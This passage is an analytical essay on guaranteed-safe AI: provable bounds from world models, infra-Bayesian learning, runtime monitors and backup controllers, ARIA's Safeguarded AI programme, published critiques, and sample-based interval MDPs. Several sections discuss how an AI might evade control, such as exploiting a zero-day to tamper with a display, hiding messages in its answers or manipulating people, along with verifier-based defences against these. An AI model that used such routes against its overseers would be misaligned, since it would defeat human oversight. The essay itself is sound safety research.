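for every C in I, the probability of an unsafe outcome when starting from C is at most p%

The engineers only need to know that the actual C belongs to I, not which C it is or how likely each one is.

Small differences grow quickly in a chaotic system, so a range of starting conditions soon becomes useless. If the range doubles in width at every step, one that covers a thousandth of the possible values covers all of them after ten steps, and the bound then rules nothing out. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for fields that scientists already understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Dalrymple's thesis set similar conditions for the programme's first applications, where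 the main difficulty was meant to be the number of moving parts rather than a lack of scientific consensus or good measurements. The claim that bounds need less knowledge than predictions therefore applies only to fields that are already well understood.

Ammann also argues that a model can often describe one level of a system and ignore the details below it. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann notes that this model has no certified limit on its error. The robot shows that a crude model can be accurate enough in typical cases to win points, but not that it is easy to find a crude model that is also sound.

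### People as sets of behaviours

People are the hardest part of many world models to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing their possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and proving that the specification holds in every case. Each behaviour on the list may involve chance. For example, a worker might ignore a warning light 5% or 20% of the time, and the model can include both rates without an estimate of which is more likely.

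Suppose a delivery robot needs one second to stop and travels one metre while braking. If people nearby move at no more than 3 metres a second, nobody who is over 4 metres away when the robot starts to brake can touch it before it stops. The proof assumes only a maximum speed for people and allows them to move in any direction, so it covers people who are distracted, playing or trying to get hit. But 3 metres a second is too low for somebody running. Sprinters can exceed 12 metres a second, so a limit that held for everyone would require more than 13 metres of clear space, which few corridors have.

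A single AI system can combine models of different strictness. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest rigorous models for the engineered parts, such as sensors, and weaker ones for the social parts. But Ammann doesn't expect the approach to suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless the differences between people average out over a large population. Ammann also rules out chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. A limit on a pedestrian's speed bounds where they can go without modeling most of what is complicated about them, but no comparable limit is known for how a reader may respond to a sentence.

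### The objection that the world is too complex

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that nobody could model the world accurately enough. The simplest is to include doubt about the model in the guarantee, as in the bound (1 − ε)^n from the first section. A less reliable model then gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one, as long as ε is not too small.

They also argue that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate world model, so such a model must be possible. This reply has three weaknesses. First, an AI system that wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works, and it can choose a plan with predictable steps and correct its course along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could happen after an action. Second, even if an AI system contains an accurate model,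 people may not be able to read it or check it in time. Third, they are defending the possibility of good prediction, which the argument for bounds was supposed to make unnecessary.

Their last reply is that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model good enough to show that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does by other means. This is a good answer to somebody who rejects world models but trusts a test suite, because trusting the tests also requires assumptions about the conditions in which people will use the system. It doesn't show that the assumptions behind a world model are easier to get right. Ammann claims only that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't clearly need more assumptions, or more contentious ones,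 than other approaches.

### When no proof can be found

If a bound is sound but too loose, the verifier finds no proof and the AI system doesn't act. Dalrymple regards this as a safe way to fail. In an online discussion of an early version of the plan, a reader doubted that verification could work even in principle, arguing that the number of possible states and actions would be so large that a program would have to group them coarsely and lose precision. Dalrymple agreed that tighter bounds take more computing time, but argued that a program can compute sound bounds on probabilities in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. If the bounds are too weak to justify using a policy, the policy stays contained, and the result is "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI system rapidly improving itself beyond human control.

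The argument covers looseness from the calculation, because a program that rounds every range outwards can only widen the bounds. It doesn't cover errors in the model itself, such as leaving out the stuck valve described in the first section.

A flop is also safe only if people accept the result. If the verifier rejects every useful plan, a company may decide to use an AI system without a verifier. Dalrymple's thesis likewise argues that safety achieves nothing if the people who would use the system choose a riskier one instead.

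Another exchange about the plan shows how a very simple model could still be useful. A reader wanted a modest guarantee that a screen would always correctly display which program a computer was running. An AI system might tamper with the display by exploiting a *zero-day*, a software flaw the defenders don't yet know about, so the reader asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw. The reply was that the model only has to recognize when it can't rule out that an action exploits a flaw. Developers would reject such actions and penalize them during training, so that the AI system learned to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify.

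Proving that one particular action doesn't exploit any unknown flaws in a computer requires less knowledge than proving that the computer has none. The latter is extremely hard, but the former may be easy. For example, an action that adds two numbers and prints the result uses very little of the machine. The plan's defenders admitted that safety was only half of the problem, since even a sponge would satisfy a specification that asked only for harmlessness. The AI system is also supposed to do critical work, and they considered it an open question how much useful work such a filter would let through. The reader still doubted that even the guarantee about the screen would be possible soon for an AI system that did anything useful.

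### Infra-Bayesianism

Using a model that leaves things open also requires a theory of how an AI system should learn and choose with it. Ammann and Dalrymple both point to *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020 to address a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses, each assigning a probability to every possible observation, and it shifts weight towards the ones that predict well. The usual guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true. But the real world, which includes the learner itself, people and other machines, is far too complex for any hypothesis that fits in a computer to describe exactly. If every hypothesis is false, the learner can become confident in a bad one.

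An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be true without being a full description. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define a hypothesis M as a rule that maps each action a to a closed convex set M(a) of probability distributions over what the learner may observe. M is true if the actual distribution always lies in M(a), whatever has happened before. In one of their examples, a robot cleans and cooks in a home. Fairly exact probabilities can describe its own movements and the objects it handles. A set of distributions describes the people in the home, who may react to the robot's past behaviour in ways nobody can predict.

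The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set:

f(a) = min over P in M(a) of the expected reward under P

The best action has the highest f(a), which is called the *maximin value*. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. According to M, its chance of arriving on time is between 0.5 and 0.9 if it takes the corridor, depending on what people do, and between 0.6 and 0.7 if it crosses the yard. The worst cases are 0.5 and 0.6, so the robot crosses the yard, and the maximin value is 0.6.

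So far this is the same worst-case choice as in an interval MDP, but the theory adds learning. The robot starts with many hypotheses, and several can be true at once. A second hypothesis might match M on the yard but put the chance in the corridor between 0.8 and 0.9, because people in this building usually step aside. If this hypothesis is true, M is also true, but looser. A good learner should discover the tighter bound and come to earn about 0.8 per delivery.

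Appel and Kosoy measure success by *regret*. Over T rounds, the regret against a true hypothesis is T times its maximin value minus the learner's expected total reward in the worst environment the hypothesis allows. A learner with low regret against every hypothesis on its list earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

They prove a bound on regret for robust MDPs, the family that includes interval MDPs, when the learner repeats a task many times. Let there be T attempts of H steps each, with S states and A actions, and suppose the total reward per attempt meets a condition that keeps it on a scale of about 0 to 1. Then some algorithm has a regret of at most about

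√(H² S³ A T)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The total grows only with the square root of T, so four times as many attempts halve the average shortfall per attempt. The best earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. Larger models are expensive, however. If the number of states doubles, the learner needs eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee on the average. The algorithm also takes too much computation to be practical, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one could match the square root. The British programme helped fund this work and also *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), a later paper that builds on the same line of research.

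The result weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because the list must still contain a true hypothesis. A hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true but guarantees nothing, so somebody has to supply hypotheses that are both true and informative. Low regret also doesn't ensure safety. It limits the total loss over many attempts, so a learner can meet the bound while making serious mistakes early on. A verifier that must approve each action in advance needs a sound model from the start.

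#### Updating on what happens

Conditioning every distribution in a set on a new observation can make an agent abandon its own best plan. Suppose that two distributions, A and B, are possible, and that under both an alarm sounds with probability one half. If the alarm stays silent, the agent gets a reward of 1 under A and 0 under B. If it sounds, the agent chooses between two actions:

| Action after the alarm | Reward under A | Reward under B | Expected total under A, before the alarm | Expected total under B, before the alarm |
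|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before the alarm, the agent should plan to be bold, because that guarantees 0.40 instead of 0.25. But once the alarm sounds, an agent that forgets the silent branch switches to the steady action, because its worst case is 0.5 and the bold action's is 0.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents the switch. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* explains that each distribution carries an added constant for the value of the branches that didn't happen. Here the constant is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. With these constants, the agent still compares 0.40 with 0.25 and stays bold. If a hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

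The paper also reports the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In its main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 lever also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is the 0.7 one, but it doesn't assign any probability to whether the world is risky.

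When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that wrongly put the chance of a risky world at 1% suffered one in 65% of runs, but a Bayesian agent with the correct figure of 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent nearly always avoided the better lever, so its median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

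The experiment supports the claim that worst-case reasoning can replace a piece of knowledge, in this case the chance that a world is risky. It also measures how much worse an agent does without that knowledge. Both agents still needed to know that a trap might exist and what it would look like. The software handles only small problems in which the agent's situation doesn't change from one choice to the next, so it's far from a world model of a power grid or a hospital.

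### Monitors and backup controllers

Supporters also propose a *runtime monitor* in case the model is unsound. When an observation falls outside the model's range, the monitor switches off the advanced AI system and hands control to a simpler, more cautious one. Ammann suggests such a monitor for cases like the table-tennis robot, where a model works well but has no certified limit on its error.

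A related design, the *black-box simplex architecture*, reduces how far ahead a proof has to look. It has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, and a backup controller that does nothing except return the system to safety. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. Dalrymple's thesis describes the check it makes before each action:

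1. The verifier tries to prove that, after the proposed action, the backup controller will still very probably be able to bring the system back to a safe state.
2. If it finds a proof in time, the action goes ahead.
3. If it doesn't, the backup controller takes over. The proof from the previous step shows that it can recover from the present state.

If the backup can recover at the start, the same reasoning applies at every later step. A proof that covers only a short time ahead therefore protects the system for as long as it runs. But if the proof shows only that the backup can "very probably" recover, the small chances of failure can add up.

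Suppose the heated room has a stronger heater, which can add up to 10 degrees an hour. The rule for the temperature is otherwise the same, with an outdoor temperature of at most 10. With this heater always on, the room could eventually approach 110 degrees, so it is impossible to prove that every way of using it is safe for equipment that fails at 60. The backup controller turns the heater off. If the room is at 50 degrees and the advanced controller selects full heat, the temperature an hour later is at most 0.9 × 50 + 1 + 10 = 56. The backup can cool the room from there, so the verifier approves. At 56 degrees, another hour of full heat could bring the room to 61.4. The verifier rejects this, the heater goes off, and the room is at most 51.4 degrees an hour later.

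This answers the objection that proofs will cover only short periods. Ammann also mentions a simpler option, in which an AI system may run for a fixed time and shuts down unless the verifier approves it again. Both designs require less knowledge, because the engineers need a reliable model of the backup but only a short-range model of everything else.

A monitor and a backup controller help less when the model is wrong. The proof that the backup can recover comes from the same model, so it may not hold if the heater's switch sticks and the backup can't turn the heater off. The monitor would detect that the temperature was too high, but by then the only safe response might have failed. The defence works best when the backup depends on fewer assumptions than the advanced controller, and when harm develops slowly enough to stop. If a machine makes DNA to order, for example, switching to a backup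 can't undo the harm after somebody has released a dangerous sequence.

### The British programme

The British programme, Safeguarded AI, has a £59m budget from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under its 2024 thesis, world models had to express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty and could not be limited to a finite number of states. AI systems would help write the models, but teams of people had to audit them, because the models would be the "root of trust" for every certificate. The specifications could compare the AI system's actions with doing nothing. One example set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI system had not acted.

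ARIA had set aside £18m for a single non-profit to train AI systems for this work. These systems would have helped experts write models, searched for proofs and produced controllers that a verifier could certify. In November 2025 the agency cancelled the plan, and it later moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to fund would probably arrive soon without its help. He also thought it more likely than not that the agency would choose no team.

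ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems, such as energy networks. According to its programme page, AI had advanced faster than projected, and the programme had been wrong to suppose that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA is now spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

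Ammann's May 2026 thesis keeps runtime monitoring and the 2024 requirements for world models and specifications. For physical systems, it still describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers all three together.

None of the reasons for these changes was that sound world models had proved too hard to build, so the changes aren't evidence against Ammann's argument. But they mean the programme will test it less directly. Software is an unusually favourable case, because people wrote it and a verifier can read every line. Only later applications will test whether loose knowledge is enough to bound outcomes in a power grid or a hospital. For scientific models of climate, epidemics or the economy, Ammann's thesis suggests that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistent model doesn't contradict itself,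 but it can still leave out something that happens.

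## The case that the judgement moves into choosing the bounds

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that bounding outcomes still requires science, because somebody has to decide what a model includes and how wide its ranges are. They think those decisions take about as much knowledge as the predictions they replace.

### The published criticisms

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, grants that a verifier might prove an AI system safe relative to a world model and a specification. But he argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit" and somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He prefers threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't, and wants formal verification to be one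 method among several.

His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for machines that make DNA. As he read it, each machine would have to prove that a sequence is safe for people, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the machine wouldn't have to judge safety. A biosafety board might list the permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to prove that it makes nothing else. This proof is much easier, but the board then has to judge which sequences are safe. If it lists a harmful one by mistake, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be valid. The board could list only sequences with a long record of safe use, but then nobody could use the machine to make a new vaccine.

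In a brief comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds also called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations are feasible without being vacuous. He gave no argument, and his claim is too strong as a general statement, since the limit of 38 degrees on the heated room is sound for the room's equations and far from vacuous. His claim is harder to dismiss where a powerful AI system deals with people and institutions. He asked for a demonstration project, but the British programme is unlikely to supply one outside software soon because it has dropped its planned work on physical systems.

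Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues from the limits of what engineers can model today. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers proved that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but nobody proved anything about the landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. In biology, one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The starting data would be just as hard to get. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

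These figures show how far away precise simulation is, but Ammann's argument doesn't need it. In the discussion of his essay, Dickson also argued that weakening a guarantee saves little work, and this does apply to bounds. He argued that a model that gave 50% confidence that a DNA machine does no harm would need almost as much detail as one that gave near certainty. He invited counterexamples, and Ammann's test of whether a virus can get into human cells looks like one, because it avoids simulating the body. But the test covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human DNA. A modeller has to know about that route to decide whether to include it.

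Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, objects that safety in an open world, where new kinds of things keep appearing, "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible" (quoted by Ammann). Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Dietterich was commenting on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay on how to prove that a car won't cause crashes. His examples of what a car would have to anticipate include toddlers, deer, kangaroos and new kinds of personal vehicles.

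The essay's proof assumes correct sensor data and does not guarantee safety when another driver or a pedestrian breaks the rules. Some such limit is necessary, because a malicious driver can always hit a careful one. But it means that the model leaves out some of what happens on a road, and that somebody had to decide, perhaps sensibly, to narrow the specification from "no crashes" to "no crashes that this car causes".

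Dietterich's word "perfect" is too strong. A sound bound only needs a wide enough set, so the delivery robot in the previous section could keep clear of people without estimating where they would walk. But somebody still has to know that nothing outside the set will occur, and in an open world some of the things outside it are ones nobody has seen.

### One number with two limits

The heated room shows the logic behind these examples. Its heater can add up to 2.8 degrees an hour, and under the room's equation the highest temperature it can reach is 28 degrees above the highest outdoor temperature. The equipment fails at 60 degrees, so a proof that it is safe needs an outdoor limit below 32. Let t be the hottest it will ever get outside while the equipment is in use, and let b be the limit that the modeller writes into the model. Then b has to satisfy

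t ≤ b < 32

Soundness requires the left-hand side, and usefulness requires the right-hand side. A usable b exists only if t is below 32.

In a town where the record is 22 degrees, almost anyone could choose a bound of 30 and be right. In a town where the record is 31, the modeller has to judge whether some future heat wave will exceed it by a degree, which is harder than forecasting an ordinary day. In a town that reaches 35, no value of b works, because the room could reach 63 degrees under this model.

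Ammann is therefore right that the modeller needn't know t exactly, but the modeller must still know whether t is above or below 32, which is harder the closer t is to 32. In a model this simple, choosing a usable bound amounts to deciding that the equipment is safe. A proof is more useful when it combines many bounds that people can judge separately, such as limits on weather, heater power and insulation, into a conclusion that nobody could have judged directly.

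But widening one bound leaves less room for the others. If the heater adds at most h degrees an hour, the proof needs b + 10h to stay below 60. If a cautious engineer raises h from 2.8 to 4, the limit on the outdoor temperature b falls from 32 degrees to 20. In a model with hundreds of ranges, a little caution in each can use up the whole margin. Somebody then has to decide which ranges to narrow, which requires knowing where the caution was excessive.

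A critic in an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about software. Being conservative "doesn't seem to buy much", the critic wrote, because a model that couldn't distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw would never let the AI system run anything. Distinguishing the two probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system itself has.

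A defender of the plan replied that the model only needs to predict the quantities in the specification, and only for the outputs the AI system might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove things about a protocol without predicting its users. The critic answered that almost anything in the world can affect the quantities in a specification, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything else. The critic added that engineers can already check bridges and protocols, so the interesting cases are the ones that existing tools can't handle but a new world model could.

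The defender suggested a model of the human body detailed enough to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Such a model would be very useful, but it would require a lot of new biology, so it is a poor example of bounds that need less science. The bridge is a better example because it shows that a proof can ignore most of the world, although somebody still has to choose how strong an earthquake to assume.

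### Choices that a modeller still makes

Even with a perfect verifier, people have to settle at least these matters:

- **Variables and causal routes:** a model of whether a virus can enter cells leaves out sequences that somebody inserts into the cells by gene editing.
- **The width of each range:** an outdoor limit of 30 degrees is sound in one town and unsound in another.
- **Which quantities vary together:** if a thermostat keeps the heater off whenever it's above 20 degrees outside, full heating and a heat wave can't coincide.
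- **How long the model stays valid:** a speed limit for people on a pavement may be too low once electric scooters arrive.
- **How much risk to accept:** a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm might be tolerable for a warehouse robot and intolerable for a machine that could make a pathogen.

For ranges and links, the cautious default is to widen the range or drop the link. In the town that reaches 35 degrees, this default makes the proof impossible. Including the thermostat lowers the room's highest possible temperature to 48 degrees and makes the proof possible again, but the proof then depends on the thermostat working. Measurements can help set a range, but methods that learn from data need their own assumptions, such as how smoothly a system behaves between measurements.

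Causal routes have no similar default, because a modeller can't include a route that nobody has thought of. Hatfield-Dodds makes this point when he says reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. A very general limit can sometimes cover unknown causes. For example, a limit on the total energy entering the room restricts its temperature whichever valve sticks. But the modeller then has to know that no energy can enter in any other way.

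The time limit on a model depends on organisations as well as physics. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, treats safety as continual redesign, in which engineers watch for anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions they designed for. Commenting on driverless cars, he warned that the biggest threat to a system is often budget cuts and turnover among the staff who maintain it. The cooling pump described earlier had at most a 1% chance of failing on a day that it started in Normal condition. If the owner lays off the technicians who service it, that chance may rise above 1% while the model stays the same.

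Choosing an acceptable level of risk is a different kind of judgement, since science can't settle it. Under the 2024 definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. Society would face that choice even if scientists could predict everything, so it isn't an objection to bounds in particular. The other four choices are, because each depends on facts about the world that the modeller may get wrong.

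### The price of admitting that the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for modellers getting some of this wrong. As described in the first section, their guarantee over n steps is (1 − ε)^n, where ε is an upper limit on the probability that the model is wrong at each step. With ε at 0.001, the guarantee falls to 0.37 after 1,000 steps, which is about six weeks for a model of the room with hourly steps. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it counts every error as a failure even though many errors would do no harm.

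To raise the figure from 0.37 to 0.99 over the same period, ε has to be about 0.00001, and somebody has to justify that number. If engineers rely on a record of past performance, they need about 300,000 steps without an error to be 95% confident that ε is that low, assuming the steps are independent and conditions stay the same. At one step an hour, that is 34 years of observations in one room, or a year in 34 rooms of the same kind.

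This is the same sort of evidence as the million miles of driving in the 2024 paper, and it has the same weakness if conditions change. The paper warns that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and it advises readers to assume they will occur. A value of ε measured before an AI system is in charge may therefore be too low afterwards.

Errors from missing causes also fit the formula badly. A model that omits a faulty type of valve may be wrong in every building that has the valve, on the same cold day, rather than at random once in a thousand hours. If an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has left out something that matters from the first step, then ε is at least 0.1 for that step, and the guarantee can't exceed 90% even for an hour.

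The allowance also brings back a kind of number that Knightian models were meant to avoid. It is a limit on the probability that the truth lies outside the model's set, which is where the modeller knows least. Writing ε down is more honest than assuming it to be zero, and reviewers can see how much the guarantee depends on it, but they can't tell from this whether a value of 0.001 is right.

### How many bits a person can withstand

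Ammann wants guaranteed-safe AI to cover systems that might be able to model and exploit human psychology. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that a system won't exploit it.

Another commenter proposed a bound on information, which says that people are safe from psychological attack as long as they receive fewer than N bits from the AI system. A bit is the information in one choice between two options. The proposal uses a method from Ammann's essay for stopping an AI system from hiding messages in its answers. The verifier accepts an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI system can then either give that answer or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit. People stay within the limit if they use the system fewer than N times.

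This is clever modelling because it needs no theory of what persuades people, but it is hard to find a good value for N. If N is zero, people are certainly safe from the AI system's messages, but the system is useless. At 20 bits it can already choose among about a million patterns of answering and declining. Nobody knows whether any of those patterns could manipulate a person, or how many bits manipulation would take. The commenter agreed that good values of N are unknown and suggested, partly as a joke, using the first few bits to find higher safe values, with volunteers taking the risk.

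The limit would probably also have to depend on time, since 1,000 bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 over a year. The AI system could send extra information through its response time or energy use. A count of bits also doesn't reflect what they are about, and declining to answer an urgent question about a failing dam could do more harm than answering a thousand arithmetic problems.

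The limit would also make the AI system much less useful. The reader who had asked about psychology wanted to know what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks for which people can prove that an answer is sound and unique. For most useful programs, other programs would do the same job, so the specification would have to single one out, for instance by asking for the shortest, and the proof would get harder. Ammann would allow a weaker version that limits how much choice the AI system has among answers. That makes more tasks possible but uses up the N bits faster.

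### Fields where usable bounds already exist

Ammann concedes much of this by recommending the method only for fields that scientists already understand well. His candidates are management and control problems in areas such as electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development. Ammann thinks the necessary science exists in more areas than people expect, and that many narrow applications could together address a wide range of problems.

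The concession fits the two-sided constraint. Electrical engineers have spent decades learning what loads, temperatures and faults a grid can meet, so they can often choose limits that are true and still leave room to operate. The modeller can reuse much of the scientific judgement they have already made. Research and development is an odder candidate, because much of its purpose is to go beyond what people understand.

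Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees on advanced AI to argue that it matters. He adds that these are often different advocates. Ammann answers that narrow applications can greatly reduce the wider risk. Secure software and power grids would give a rogue AI system, or a person misusing AI, fewer ways to cause a disaster. That is a good reason to build such applications, but it doesn't explain how to bound what an advanced AI system does in the many settings that nobody understands well enough.

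### What stating the assumptions achieves

Dickson objects that a proof covers only a simplified picture. Proponents reply that every safety method rests on assumptions, and that theirs at least states them. Ammann adds that people should be able to read and audit the models, and improve them together over time. That makes disagreements more productive. For example, somebody who doubts an outdoor limit of 30 degrees can compare it with weather records and rerun the proof with 33.

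Dietterich proposed building on this by renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proved only if the assumptions hold, and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink those assumptions. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* changed its title in response. The new name also resolves Hatfield-Dodds's puzzle about why anyone with a guarantee would need a runtime monitor. The guarantee depends on the assumptions, and the monitor looks for signs that they have failed.

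The reply is less effective against Hatfield-Dodds's main objection. Threat modelling also puts assumptions in writing, so explicitness is no reason to prefer a formal world model. The formal model's advantage is that a machine can check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, which matters most when there are too many assumptions for a person to combine. It is equally hard in both cases to establish whether the assumptions are true.

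An explicit model also shows only the assumptions that somebody thought to write down. A reviewer can question a stated range but may not notice that a cause is missing. A heating engineer who has seen valves stick might notice that the model of the room doesn't include a stuck valve. A reviewer without that experience could read every line and approve the model.

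## The case that data and AI systems can set the bounds

Some engineers use software to calculate the ranges in a world model from measurements, and some researchers have AI systems write the model. The critics assume that a person has to choose every range, but computation would replace most of that judgement if these methods worked for world models in general. So far the methods replace some of it, and the decisions left to people are fewer but harder to check.

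### From samples to probability ranges

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that builds an interval MDP for a system whose equations and noise are unknown. The program needs a simulator that it can restart from any state, and a cap, called a *Lipschitz constant*, on how strongly the next state depends on the present one. If the constant is L, two states a distance d apart lead to next states at most L × d apart, given the same control input and random disturbance. In the heated room, an extra degree now means an extra 0.9 degrees an hour later, so L is 0.9.

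The program works in six steps:

1. It divides a bounded part of the state space into box-shaped regions, each of which becomes one state of the model. Everything outside becomes a single extra state that counts as failure.
2. For each region and control input, it samples transitions from the simulator.
3. Around each sampled result, it draws a box large enough to contain the result from every other starting point in the region under the same disturbance. The Lipschitz constant determines the size of this box.
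4. For each possible next region, it counts the boxes that lie wholly inside the region and the boxes that touch it.
5. It turns the two counts into the lower and upper ends of a probability range with the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a standard method for bounding an unknown probability from a number of independent trials.
6. Robust value iteration then finds a policy and a lower bound on its probability of success.

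In the heated room, suppose every sample for the region from 20 to 21 degrees starts at the centre, 20.5. No other temperature in the region is more than 0.5 degrees away, so starting elsewhere in it could have made each result up to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 degrees higher or lower. A sample that ends at 21.5 therefore represents the range 21.05 to 21.95, which lies inside the region from 21 to 22. A sample that ends at 21.3 represents 20.85 to 21.75, which overlaps two regions without lying fully inside either.

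Suppose that, of 1,000 samples, 400 lie inside the region from 21 to 22 and 700 touch it. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of moving to that region is between about 0.35 and 0.75. More samples would narrow this range by at most 0.05 at each end. The remaining gap, from 0.40 to 0.70, comes from the width of the region and the size of the cap, so closing it requires smaller regions.

Any finite sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The user sets an overall limit on the probability of this, and DARSY divides that limit equally among all the ranges in the model. In the benchmarks the limit is 0.001, so a run of the program has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false bound.

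### What the benchmarks found

Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on 13 benchmarks, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples for each combination of region and input. They then ran each policy 1,000 times in the simulator. These are the results for five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | States in the model | Certified with 1,000 samples | Certified with 10,000 | Certified with 100,000 | Simulated success rate (policy from 10,000 samples) |
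|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature control, one variable | 102 | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
| Temperature control, two variables | 145 | 0.768 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Vehicle that must cross a carpet if it gets wet | 901 | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 40,201 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 0.967 |
| Car climbing a hill | 250,501 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |

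In all 13 benchmarks the certified bound was below the simulated success rate, as it should be.

Much of the gap comes from events that never occurred in the samples. An event that doesn't happen in 1,000 trials may still have a probability above zero, so the upper end of its range must be above zero too. The hill-climbing model has about 32 million ranges, so each gets a very small share of the permitted error. At that level of confidence, the upper end for an event never seen is about 2.5% with 1,000 samples, 0.25% with 10,000 and 0.025% with 100,000. The adversary can send that much probability to the failure state at every step. Over about 105 steps, this alone would reduce the bound to roughly 0.07, 0.77 and 0.97 for the three sample sizes, close to what DARSY certified.

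Grouping regions helps for a similar reason. If the samples never reach any of 100 neighbouring regions, a separate range of 0 to 0.25% for each region allows the adversary to move 25% of the probability there. A single range for the whole group allows only 0.25%. With 100,000 samples, adding group ranges raised the bound for the pendulum from 0.622 to 0.743. On another temperature benchmark, it raised the bound from 0 to 0.738.

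Ranges that start at zero also limit which proof methods work. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) points out that such ranges let the adversary remove a transition, changing which states the system can reach. A standard technique for ordinary MDPs is then unreliable for some properties of endless runs, and the verifier has to use a more demanding one.

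DARSY builds on *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025), which tested the basic method on a simulated car that had to park without entering forbidden areas. The test used 200 million samples, about 11,000 for each combination of region and input, to build a model with 144 states. The model took about 72 minutes to build, and all of it was correct with at least 95% confidence. The bounds were vacuous when the program calculated reachable sets for whole regions, but dividing each region into nine cells for this calculation gave useful bounds from the same number of samples.

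### The cost of sampling

The model of the hill-climbing car used 100,000 samples for each of three inputs in each of about 250,000 regions, for a total of about 75 billion transitions. A laptop simulated them and built the model in about 17 minutes. A physical machine making one transition a second would take about 2,400 years, and someone would have to return it to the right starting state each time. Badings and colleagues note that their method also works on a fixed set of experimental data, but few machines could supply enough data.

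In practice, the program usually bounds what a simulator does. The 99.9% confidence covers the sampling from that simulator, but not the possibility that the real machine can do something the simulator can't.

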